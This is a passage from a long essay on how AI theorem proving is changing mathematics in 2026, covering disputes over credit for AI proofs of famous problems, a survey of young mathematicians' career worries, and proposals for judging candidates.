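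On the same day as Litt's talk, Scientific American published a much more cheerful account of how AI affects conversation, an interview with Yang-Hui He, a mathematician and physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (Bischoff, *Can AI make mathematics more human?*). In 2017 He trained a simple neural network on Calabi–Yau manifolds, the high-dimensional shapes that string theorists study, and it predicted some of their properties remarkably well. Since then he has gone from field to field like a "traveling salesman", asking people whether they have data with hidden structure. He argues that AI makes mathematics more human because a number theorist and an expert on differential equations, who may not be able to follow each other's work, can both talk about patterns in data.

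Litt and Yang-Hui He are describing different tools. When a network finds an unexplained pattern, people have a reason to discuss it, because somebody still has to explain it. But if a system can finish a colleague's proof overnight, mathematicians may prefer to keep their unfinished work to themselves. Systems that finish proofs have improved the most since the summer.

Some things go well in 2028. Translating proofs into Lean becomes cheap and reliable, and the translations expose many errors in the literature, which mathematicians and models then repair. (It is not very expensive even now, as djbinder puts the average at $940 for 49 problems.) Litt doesn't think people will have to check the formal statements, because he expects models to do that well too. But a paper's Lean version can differ from its prose version in ways that readers miss, so people can trust that the theorem is true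 without being able to trust the ideas in the text. This does damage only if hardly anyone later works out the argument, and the rewards of 2027 would give people little reason to do so.

In this scenario, from 2029 onwards, models do everything that research mathematicians do now, including building theories and proposing conjectures. People do a kind of "lab science" with AI agents, perhaps steering the computing towards questions they like. The scenario then depends on how new mathematicians are trained, because mathematicians who have published for years without understanding their own papers cannot teach students to understand mathematics.

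That would be enough for human understanding to stall. Mathematics itself would stall only if something else also went wrong, because systems that are superhuman at every part of research could presumably carry on without people. One possibility is that universities and companies pay for papers by the thousand, so the systems produce those instead of anything deeper. Litt's follow-up essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), makes the same distinction, saying that in this future the way institutions work causes human understanding to stall, and that progress in the abstract might stall too. Litt also calls the outcome "plausibly the default" if academic mathematics fails to adapt, although he expects it to adapt.

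Litt would not try to save the profession by moving people into work that models still do badly, such as exposition, because the models might be good at it before universities had finished reorganising. Kra is more hopeful about that kind of work. When Michael Hopkins of Harvard objected at MIT that people will still want to be pioneers, she replied that they can be pioneers in communicating mathematics. Litt's advice seems safer for a department planning thirty years ahead, but Kra's may be better for someone choosing what to work on next year.

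### Who is mathematics for?

Litt accepts that AI will do much of the mathematics and wants institutions to change. Others want to keep AI away from certain problems, or ban it from mathematics altogether, so that people still have something to discover. Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts, thinks they confuse the purpose of research with the pleasure of doing it. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but insist on years of experiments because they learn so much from them. Withholding solutions to mathematical problems is hard to justify if solving them benefits the public, and if it doesn't, the public may ask why it is paying for the work. Juhász believes the public does benefit, and notes that researchers have used differential equations and topology in work on detecting and treating cancer.

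This is a strong argument against a ban, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about the field. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but most theorems in pure mathematics are of little use to anyone who doesn't understand them. Juhász partly allows for this, because he is thinking of proofs that people can read. At MIT, Hopkins called the October papers "nonsense" and said they contained strange ideas. He can hardly have meant that all the theorems were false, since Lean has checked many of them.

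Juhász also compares opponents of AI to a coachman who sees the first cars and argues that the real point of travel is the scenery. He perhaps concedes more than he intended, because although travellers gained a great deal from cars, coachmen lost their jobs.

More optimistically, he argues that most solved problems lead to deeper questions, so a field that reaches its goal still has work to do. Ben Green was similarly hopeful in late October, when he opened a meeting on mathematics and AI at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, he saw a potential golden age but warned that "much of what we value is under threat". He had organised the meeting with Jon Keating, also of Oxford, and more than 750 people followed it online in addition to a packed hall. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members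 had urged the society's president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency". Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, wonders whether a conference was the response they wanted.

Green's remarks are consistent, because mathematics could have a golden age of results while mathematicians lose the jobs, habits and conversations they care about.

Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, gives a philosophical reason to doubt that mathematics can be finished. She presents AI as a transformative chapter in mathematics, but not the last one. Under what she calls the "checklist model", progress means solving the major problems listed at some fairly recent point in history. Under her "generative encounter model", progress is open-ended because people keep renegotiating what they want from mathematics.

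AI could in principle complete mathematics if the field were a checklist, but not if mathematics continues for as long as people have mathematical purposes. The second conclusion is partly a matter of definition, since mathematics in that sense could continue with a few dozen enthusiasts. Kasirzadeh treats how to educate future mathematicians and how to organise their rewards as separate questions, which her model of progress doesn't settle.

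Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a more practical complaint in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), published on 4 December. He argues that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and he would rather they decided what they want to happen. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes its theme as a final stronghold for people, the power to impose their will about which mathematics is interesting. That power is limited because AI companies decide what their unreleased models work on, though mathematicians can decide what to teach, publish and discuss.

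### Chess, Go and invariant theory

Computers have been better than the best people at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016, yet people still play both games, and some make a living from it. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that chess is thriving. djbinder thinks the closest precedent for what mathematicians are going through is the experience of Go players after AlphaGo, but that the comparison fails because mathematics is cumulative. Two Go professionals can still find out which of them is better, but once a theorem has a proof, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

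People enjoy watching humans play chess even though a phone could beat them, but a journal would be unlikely to publish a proof of a known theorem just because someone had found it without help. Some mathematical activities, such as the olympiads, do resemble chess. Windows on Theory accepts that recreational and competitive mathematics will have their own standards, but argues that an academic field could not survive without AI, because people who care about applications have to use whatever is true.

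Invariant theory is djbinder's example of a field that declined because somebody solved its main problem. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same under a change of coordinates. For ax² + bx + c, one invariant is b² − 4ac. For x² − 5x + 6, it equals 25 − 24 = 1. Replacing x with x + 1 gives x² − 3x + 2, and the invariant is still 9 − 8 = 1. Nineteenth-century mathematicians spent decades calculating complete lists of basic invariants for more complicated expressions. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite list exists in a huge range of cases, without calculating the lists, and interest in the subject soon faded.

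djbinder asks whether the same could happen to mathematics as a whole. But invariant theory came back. Hilbert's method became part of the foundation of modern algebra, and in the 1960s David Mumford turned invariant theory into a tool for classifying geometric shapes. The subject had run out of the questions people were asking in 1890, but there were others. This took about seventy years, which is no help to a specialist who needs a job now. It also took people who understood Hilbert's proof well enough to use it for something else.

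### What the evidence says about knowledge, understanding and jobs

There is very little evidence that mathematical knowledge is about to stop growing. Of the 300 most-mentioned problems on djbinder's list, 95 were solved between May and the start of December. Before 2026, problems in every part of the list had about a 1 per cent chance of being solved in a given year, and at that rate 95 solutions would have taken more than 25 years. Since May, the annual rate has been between 38 and 95 per cent, depending on the part of the list, and it does not fall steadily from the famous problems to the less famous ones.

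We can't tell from a list of existing problems whether anyone will pose good new ones. If only people can do that, a decline in human understanding could eventually slow the growth of knowledge. But that condition is hard to reconcile with Litt's premise, since a system that is superhuman at all of mathematics would also ask better questions.

Whether human understanding is declining depends on how one measures it. Suppose mathematicians understand 90 of 100 known theorems. AI then proves another 300, and mathematicians come to understand 60 of them. They now understand 150 theorems, but their share of all known theorems has dropped from 90 per cent to 37.5 per cent.

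The share has almost certainly fallen in 2026, because AI systems produced so much so quickly. The total may well have risen, since people have learned new ideas from AI proofs, including the one about unit distances. For the total to fall, experts would have to retire without training successors, which would take decades to show. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) includes the warning that if mathematicians don't adapt, "there's just no more math in 50 years". That time scale is plausible, because someone who starts a doctorate now will probably retire around 2070, but a few months of data can't confirm or refute the warning.

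The fear for research jobs is the most immediate, but the evidence for it so far is mainly expectations. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono told about 150 people at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might graduate into a profession that "might not even exist". Quanta Magazine describes the audience as angry and frustrated. Ono had left academia for Axiom, an AI company, so he has an interest in people believing that the technology is powerful. But Aaronson, a professor, also doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. After the August meeting at OpenAI, Andrew Sutherland, who checked the Riemann proof, told a reporter that what happens to mathematicians may be an early warning for other intellectual work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If he is right, mathematicians who lose research jobs will also find fewer jobs to move to.

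Higher productivity could increase or reduce the number of jobs. If every mathematician became 50 per cent more productive, as dynomight reports being, a department could do the same research with a third fewer people or 50 per cent more research with the same staff. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) compares proofs that take far less effort to batteries at 1 per cent of today's price. People would find new uses for such batteries and rebuild the energy system around them. Easier proofs might likewise create work for mathematicians that was impractical before.

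Most mathematicians who do research at a university also hold a teaching post, and the number of those posts depends partly on how many students enrol. If fears about AI put students off studying mathematics, the field could therefore shrink even if AI replaced no professors.

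## Who gets credit for an AI proof, and how should companies announce one?

Careers in mathematics depend on theorems, so it matters who gets the credit for a new one. Accounts of the Riemann proof already differ on who should get it. In *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) writes of an Anthropic employee who used an AI tool. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) names the model first in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

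Alpöge's own account is somewhere in between. As a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and he tried to learn every tool that might help. This autumn he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to try them. Claude then took over in an area of number theory that Alpöge says he has little mastery of. The argument repeats a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to control a sum over the numbers up to X. When X is a million, that is a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

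He also thanked 17 people by name and praised his competitors. He recognised an argument that OpenAI had quietly included among its results as a weaker form of the method he went on to use. The timeline of his work begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's mass release, so the release may well have prompted it.

A list of authors cannot show all this. Signing a paper normally means that the authors found the argument and can answer questions about it, but Alpöge admits that he published before he had mastered the mathematics around his proof. Readers would learn more from a dated statement of who contributed what, and his note already contains a rough one.

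### The Masullo manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, used his teaching blog to post a 940-page draft by the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo. Vakil (2026) described it in *Hurried Announcement* as a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, "all human, with no AI". He was at a meeting of the society's trustees and about to chair an hours-long session. His post went up at 18:18 UTC, just as Sutherland's computers finished rechecking Alpöge's files with Lean's kernel.

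Masullo had started the work 12 years earlier. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied the manuscript for months and given extensive feedback, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and announce the result only after enough people had read the manuscript. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) adds that Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps, and that Masullo wanted to use the year to close them.

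The manuscript, *The Music of the Primes*, builds on a formula by André Weil that calculates the same total in two ways, from the primes and from the zeros of the zeta function. Small tables of numbers have a similar property. In the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the diagonal entries add up to 2 + 2 = 4. The same table, used as a map of the plane, stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 1, and 3 + 1 is also 4. Mathematicians call this total the trace. In 1998 Alain Connes turned Weil's formula into a statement about a trace, but his version worked only for finitely many primes.

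APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains how Masullo tried to include all the primes. He cuts an infinite relative of the table into pieces, prime by prime, and argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing to the trace, which leaves the case Connes had dealt with. He then measures functions so coarsely that only zeros within a narrow strip around the centre line show up in the total. Since the strip can be as narrow as he likes, he concludes that every zero is on the line. This works only if the total calculated from the primes stays the same as the strip narrows. Otherwise there could be zeros off the line that the method fails to detect.

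People using AI found errors in the draft within eight hours of the release. According to the Indian news agency IANS (2026), several mathematicians found problems with the help of different models, and Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept the proof. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by Scientific American, quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript is "undergoing major revision". According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself considered it far from ready by 25 November.

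The approach may still succeed. Wiles needed more than a year to fix the gap in his proof of Fermat's last theorem. A repaired manuscript would also prove something new, because it would cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's theorem does. But Alpöge expects his own method to extend further with more time, so someone else may again prove the wider result first.

Conrad said that Vakil and Masullo had faced "two unpalatable options": releasing an unfinished paper, or watching an AI company claim the historic credit first. The draft could no longer win Masullo priority for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge had already released a complete proof and Masullo did not have one. It did establish a date for his ideas. If he had published a year later, readers would have wondered how much he had taken from Alpöge's code. But releasing it early also meant that strangers would find his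 mistakes in public, when colleagues could have found many of them in private.

The headline in 大皖新闻 contrasts six weeks of AI work with twelve years of human work. The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, since Alpöge had been preparing since he was a student and Claude had learned from the writings of generations of mathematicians.

### One day after the stock market listing

Alpöge found the proof on a Sunday night, which must have been 15 November, four days before Anthropic's shares started trading and five days before he published. His message to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, began "Hypothetically, if I were to have". Proving a famous theorem is excellent publicity for a company in its first week on the stock market, so people were bound to suspect a commercial motive.

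He anticipated this in his note, calling the timing "horrible" and the "obvious cynical view" of it false. He wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect" and that he alone was responsible for feeling that he could not wait any longer. He did not say what the constraint was, but it was probably the listing, because companies have to be careful about what they say publicly while selling shares.

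The dates support him on one point, because a company that wanted a higher price for its new shares would have announced the proof before selling them. The dates are weaker evidence on whether Anthropic benefited, since good news can also raise the price of shares that are already trading. Masullo would have lost his year of quiet revision whatever the motive was.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

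OpenAI had faced a worse argument in September. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the origins of its Navier–Stokes proof were circulating among mathematicians before the company announced it on 8 September. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proofs from the same day were about other fluid equations, so the argument was mainly over whether one team had used the other's work.

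Buckmaster says that he and a collaborator had made significant progress in August and that OpenAI took advantage of it. *OpenAI Claims Breakthrough in Navier-Stokes Equation* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, presents this as an allegation of copying. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) gives a more cautious version, in which Buckmaster and Alpöge say their work may have influenced OpenAI's result without attribution. They had developed that work partly in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

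One possibility is that OpenAI heard that two specialists were making progress and decided to try the problem itself, which is what Buckmaster complained of at the time. Researchers have always reacted to rumours, but this kind has become more valuable. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the problem, and a company would want to know that a problem is within reach before spending millions of dollars on such a search. If a rumour did prompt the search, OpenAI owed the two mathematicians an acknowledgement, though hardly a share in the authorship.

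If OpenAI's staff had read the Codex sessions, or the model had learned from them, that would be much more serious. Customers who used a company's tools on an unsolved problem would then be helping the company solve it before they did. But Buckmaster and Alpöge claim only that their work may have had an influence. A resemblance between the two sets of proofs would be weak evidence, because both teams could draw on the same published work. For example, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already constructed blow-ups for related equations with an outside force.

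Voss calls OpenAI's result an "88-hour" proof. If that is how long the search took, OpenAI could have started in September and still finished by the 8th. This timing fits Buckmaster's account and an independent decision equally well. OpenAI's records should show when the search began, what instructions the agents received and whether the model's training included Codex sessions. An outside mathematician who promised confidentiality could inspect them and report only the answers.

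The dispute is also partly between rival companies, because Alpöge already worked for Anthropic. He doesn't seem to have held a grudge, since he praised the people at OpenAI in his November note for their "good taste" in mathematics. *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026) judges the credit to be murky, which is still about right.

### Who gets the million dollars?

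부산일보's *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026) relays a BBC report of 2 December that the Clay Mathematics Institute was struggling over who should receive its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued two days later, calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but adds that the road to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed. It still stands by their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and it sees value in taking its time.

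The Lean check is not enough to win the prize, because the rules require a solution to appear in a recognised publication, then stand for two years and gain general acceptance. Alpöge has promised to write up his proof properly but has not yet done it, so an award before 2029 is unlikely.

The only Millennium prize awarded so far was for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered the prize to Perelman alone in 2010. That precedent favours whoever finds a proof over those who later make it understandable. Perelman turned the money down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, deserved as much credit as he did.

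The rules do allow for someone in Hamilton's position. In September theHigherGeometer quoted a clause under which the institute considers whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution". If it does, the institute can mention the earlier work in the citation or recommend a share of the award for its author. theHigherGeometer imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since their programme had led to the solution and the institute could not give the prize to an AI.

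This clause would not help Masullo, because Alpöge's proof does not depend on his manuscript. It also would not settle Buckmaster's complaint, which concerns work he had not yet published. The institute also has to decide which Navier–Stokes proof counts, OpenAI's from September or the stronger one that Alpöge and Buckmaster found in November. It has so far referred only to "claims" that the problem is settled. The prize money can hardly matter to the companies, since djbinder estimates that OpenAI's search cost more than twice as much.

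### What mathematicians have asked for

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medallists, more than a third of everyone who has won the medal, signed an open letter. According to Voss's summary, they criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

OpenAI's October release, less than four weeks later, fell short on verification because most of the papers came without a Lean proof. OpenAI later promised better explanations and citations, which answers part of the criticism. Anthropic's Riemann announcement did far better on verification because anyone could run the code that day. It did worse at helping readers understand the proof, although Anthropic was probably more considerate in withholding the unreadable prose draft than it would have been in publishing it.

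Some mathematicians do not think the companies have done anything wrong. Aaronson argues that open problems are there for anyone to try. That view is compatible with what the medallists asked for, because a company can attempt any problem it likes and still check its proofs and cite its sources. His argument is a better answer to people who want companies to leave certain problems alone.

The students behind the "Mathathon" at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) faced both kinds of objection. According to Quanta Magazine, the event began in August, when Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old undergraduate, suggested that he and his friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits but expected an offer of about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI promised to match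 it.

Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, then drafted the letter against the event. The signatories feared "mathematical slop", and they also feared that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads." The second fear was reasonable, since a company that supplies the model and the computing power can easily present a student's theorem as its own success.

Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought the organisers and some of the critics together. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results. This largely removed the contest over credit, because nobody can be first to prove a theorem that has been known for decades. A shorter proof still helps everyone learning the theorem. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, began collecting long and difficult proofs. One fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific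 Journal of Mathematics* and runs to more than 250 pages.

OpenAI abruptly withdrew its sponsorship as the talks were starting, and Anthropic and the organisers later agreed to part ways. A nonprofit led by Tao and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding. The two sides announced the new format in a joint statement in late September and planned the event for mid-November. Tao said there had been less disagreement than the first reports suggested. Interest was evenly divided, though, as about 2,000 people had signed the letter and another 2,000 had applied to take part or to judge.

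The compromise worked because the students could choose a different goal. A company that wants to show what its model can do will still prefer a famous open problem, so the Mathathon offers little guidance on how to announce a solution to one.

### Proving the date without publishing the proof

Companies announce quickly partly because a rival may be only hours behind. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day, so if either had waited a month as a courtesy, it would have lost the credit.

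Scientists had a similar problem in the seventeenth century. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that the force of a spring is proportional to how far it is stretched. This let him prove that he had known the law in 1676 without revealing it at the time.

A company could do this today with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. If Alpöge had posted the fingerprint of his Lean code on 16 November, he could have waited months and then shown that he had that exact code on that date. The method suits formal proofs best, because someone could post the fingerprint of a prose proof with a gap in it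 and then argue for years about whether the gap was serious.

Alpöge would not have learned from a fingerprint that Masullo existed. But Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, knew about the manuscript, so a confidential call to him might have been enough for the two sides to agree on a date. Even a confidential call would have been delicate in the week of the listing, because the news could have moved Anthropic's share price.

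Waiting also has a drawback, since other people would keep working on a problem that somebody had already solved. A few months seems a reasonable limit. Companies would have less reason to hurry if journals and prize committees treated the date of the fingerprint as the date of discovery.

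## What happens to young mathematicians?

If an AI company proves a theorem first, a professor who was working on it still has a job, but a doctoral student may lose the result that was supposed to lead to one. In September 2026 three graduate students at MIT asked others in their department how they felt about AI, and described the answers in an open letter. They then sent a longer questionnaire to other universities. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports the 268 replies.

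### Who answered the survey

The form was open from 17 September to 8 October. Colleagues elsewhere passed it on, often through department email lists, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. Graduate students sent about 85 per cent of the replies, and postdocs, who have a doctorate and a temporary research job, sent the rest. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, with some in Canada, India and four European countries.

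Brandenberger and colleagues do not regard this as rigorous data collection. They warn that their opinions may have affected the questions and which groups they contacted, and that young mathematicians disagree widely.

People also chose whether to answer, which can badly distort a result. Suppose 40 of a department's 100 students are worried about AI, and 30 per cent of them reply but only 10 per cent of the others do. Then 12 of the 18 replies, or two thirds, come from worried students, although most of the department is not worried. The real form spread partly by word of mouth, so nobody can say how many people saw it and ignored it.

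The survey opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, when people may have been unusually gloomy. But almost everyone replied before the October release, and everyone before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since.

### How worried are they?

Most of the results are in charts. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) both report the percentages from those charts. A tenure-track job is one that can become permanent.

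| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher | 266 |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier | 262 |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it | 230 |

The first row attracted the most attention. DeepTech, for example, said in the headline of *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) that AI had made 70 per cent of graduate students think of leaving. But the question was only whether the chance of staying had gone up or down over the last couple of months, so a student whose chance fell from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as one whose chance fell from 90 to 10. The question also did not mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, since the questionnaire was about AI, but some may have been thinking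 of research budgets.

Young scientists have lost confidence for other reasons before. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that a third of those planning academic research careers changed their minds in the spring of 2025, while the American government was tightening its policies on science funding and international students. AAU, an association of research universities, gives details of what appears to be the same survey. It covered 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories, whose answers are very unlikely to have had much to do with AI theorem provers.

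A separate question in the mathematicians' survey did ask about AI. According to Radar Digital, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of it. About twenty people, or 8 per cent, had decided to, which is far from 70 per cent leaving.

But the worry is too widespread to be explained by who chose to answer. Even if people whose chances had fallen were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be about 44 per cent.

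### Daily work with a model

Among respondents who described how they use AI, 85 per cent use it to search the literature, 68 per cent to look for errors and 54 per cent to prove particular results, while 13 per cent have generated complete proofs with it. Some clearly benefit. One understands papers much faster because most questions no longer have to wait for a meeting with an adviser. Another gets stuck less often but has missed a few obvious observations that the model didn't suggest, because it is hard to look for more ideas when several are already on the screen.

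Others use AI mainly because their competitors do. One respondent would rather never use it in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up. This respondent would follow strict rules if the whole field agreed on them. Another avoids AI in order to learn to solve problems, and sees students who use it publish more.

Keeping up also costs money. Of the 181 people who said how they pay for a subscription, 62 per cent pay at least part of it themselves. According to DeepTech, about 17 per cent of all respondents spend $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro, or $2,400 a year, which is a lot for a graduate student. One respondent fears a "class struggle" between those who can and cannot afford the most powerful models.

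The survey also adds to the stories of secrecy that Litt had heard from colleagues. A research group showed some unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. DeepTech reported that the visitor had broken an agreement not to use AI. According to the respondent, only the group itself had made that commitment, and people were upset because the visitor had given no warning. That seems easier to prevent than a broken agreement, since a group can tell visitors its rules before discussing its work.

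Relations with supervisors have also changed. One respondent said several professors had sent them AI-generated proofs to check, and felt downgraded from collaborator to "machine checker". Another had noticed that when students asked for human help, professors referred them to AI.

A third respondent recalled doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student, which led to a first paper and a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. A model could now do those calculations, but the respondent still wants supervisors to give such projects to students. This is good advice, and little is lost by following it as long as nobody expects the student to work as fast as a model.

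### Would they stay to explain AI proofs?

Brandenberger and colleagues asked people whether they would still want a career in mathematics if digesting proofs became the main creative task. They defined digestion broadly, to include talks, surveys, textbooks and conversations with other mathematicians. According to DeepTech, more than half of respondents would rather leave.

This is surprising because, when respondents chose their favourite aspects of mathematics, understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty came ahead of solving problems. One might expect people who care most about understanding to like a job that consists of understanding things.

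Several written answers suggest why they don't. One respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who crosses it has never touched the rock in the valley and does not know why the bridge had to be there. This respondent thinks people come to understand a problem through failed attempts, so reading the solution is a poor substitute. Others doubt that anyone would pay for the work. One finds it hard to imagine large-scale funding for digestion and suspects that the idea comes mostly from people who already have tenure.

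A minority would be content. One person had never cared most about being first to prove something: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thinks that quitting because AI is better at research is inconsistent with believing that mathematics is beautiful in itself. That is a fair argument for continuing to learn mathematics, but it doesn't help anyone find a paid job.

### Professors and students

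On 1 December, KQED's Forum brought together Steven Strogatz, who holds a named chair, and two graduate students, Henry Bosch and Hanna Mularczyk, to discuss what mathematics means to them, how AI is changing their relationship with it and what will become of their careers. The last subject is more pressing for the students than for Strogatz.

In October, Radiolab's *Math Vs Machine* followed Strogatz as he grappled with the idea that humanity's effort to understand the world might be ending. A student can share that fear but also needs a job in a year or two. Mularczyk and her co-authors started their survey partly because the best-known views on AI came from famous mathematicians speaking "from the safety of a secure job".

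Baker, an established professor, calls AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career". He has used it to prove and formalise new theorems, write software and prepare teaching notes. A doctoral student could use AI in the same ways, but would then have to persuade a hiring committee that some of the ability was their own.

Age does not fully explain mathematicians' views of AI, though. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations in Philadelphia in the summer with more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to people about to start graduate school. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. A fair number seemed to expect it to complement human talent.

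Those conversations took place at about the time of OpenAI's August results, when the mood was already changing. The day after the results came out, Tasmin Chu, the Caltech student who later drafted the letter against the Mathathon, wrote that language models were an existential threat to the mathematical community, the news site Coda Story reports. Her essay, *Mathematicians need to act*, describes top mathematicians she knew as "crashing out".

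Job security may explain more than age does. Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol tried to look into this with an open questionnaire that asks people about their place in the profession and the economy as well as their opinions. Hagen (2026) says in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* that it will not be a rigorous survey, but the answers are public, so readers can see whether an optimistic answer comes from someone with a permanent post.

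### What a paper used to show

A list of theorems was always an imperfect measure of a mathematician, as Bessis's career illustrates, and AI has made it much worse. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that a model can now produce a decent, sometimes excellent, result within an hour with little or no human help.

An invented example shows how much information a committee can lose when AI helps applicants prove theorems. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are exceptionally able. Before AI, 80 per cent of these 20 have proved a hard theorem, and so have 10 per cent of the other 80. That makes 16 exceptional applicants and 8 others, so two-thirds of those with a hard theorem are exceptional. Now suppose that with AI the shares rise to 90 and 70 per cent. Then 18 exceptional applicants and 56 others have a hard theorem, so only about a quarter of those with one are exceptional, compared with a fifth of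 all applicants.

The theorems in this example are all correct and may all be interesting, but they no longer help the committee choose. One survey respondent has a couple of papers that are essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and says they are "good for my CV, but I am not proud of them." Another asks how a committee will know that a young person is clever if an AI system can replicate their papers, and notes that senior researchers proved their ability before this was possible.

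### Three ways to judge a candidate

Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to spend much more time with candidates and to judge them on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, rather than on papers alone. They aim to replace an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records with one that values understanding, judgement and communication.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University of China proposes that committees keep judging papers but give no credit for any component that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory might still earn credit. Authors would say what they used AI for, but they would gain nothing by hiding it because the committee would apply the same rule to every paper.

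In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates (2026) argues that mathematicians should rethink how they reward expertise, and calls for a new way of assessing which questions and answers matter, with people back at the centre. A committee that followed this idea would look for good judgement about which questions are worth asking.

A hypothetical candidate, Ruth, took an open problem about networks from a published list, and a model found a proof overnight. She then spent two months on the proof, saw that one of its lemmas was unnecessary, and can now explain every step at a blackboard.

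Etingof and Gerovitch's committee would probably be impressed, because an hour of questions would show how well she understands the subject. Under Guo's rule she would get very little credit, because somebody else posed the problem, a model found the proof, and a model might also have removed the lemma. She would keep some credit for taking responsibility for the result. A committee inspired by Yates would ask why she picked this problem from the list. She would do well if she had seen that it mattered for something else, but not if she had picked it because it looked easy.

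The verdicts change for a second candidate, Tom, who noticed that two fields were studying versions of the same question and stated a conjecture that covers both. A model proved this conjecture too, but Tom cannot follow the hardest part of the proof. He would struggle in an oral examination, yet Guo and Yates would both give him a lot of credit for the question. They would disagree only if models could generate such questions themselves, as Gowers expects they will. Guo would then have to subtract Tom's contribution as well, while Yates would presumably still want people to judge which questions are worth answering.

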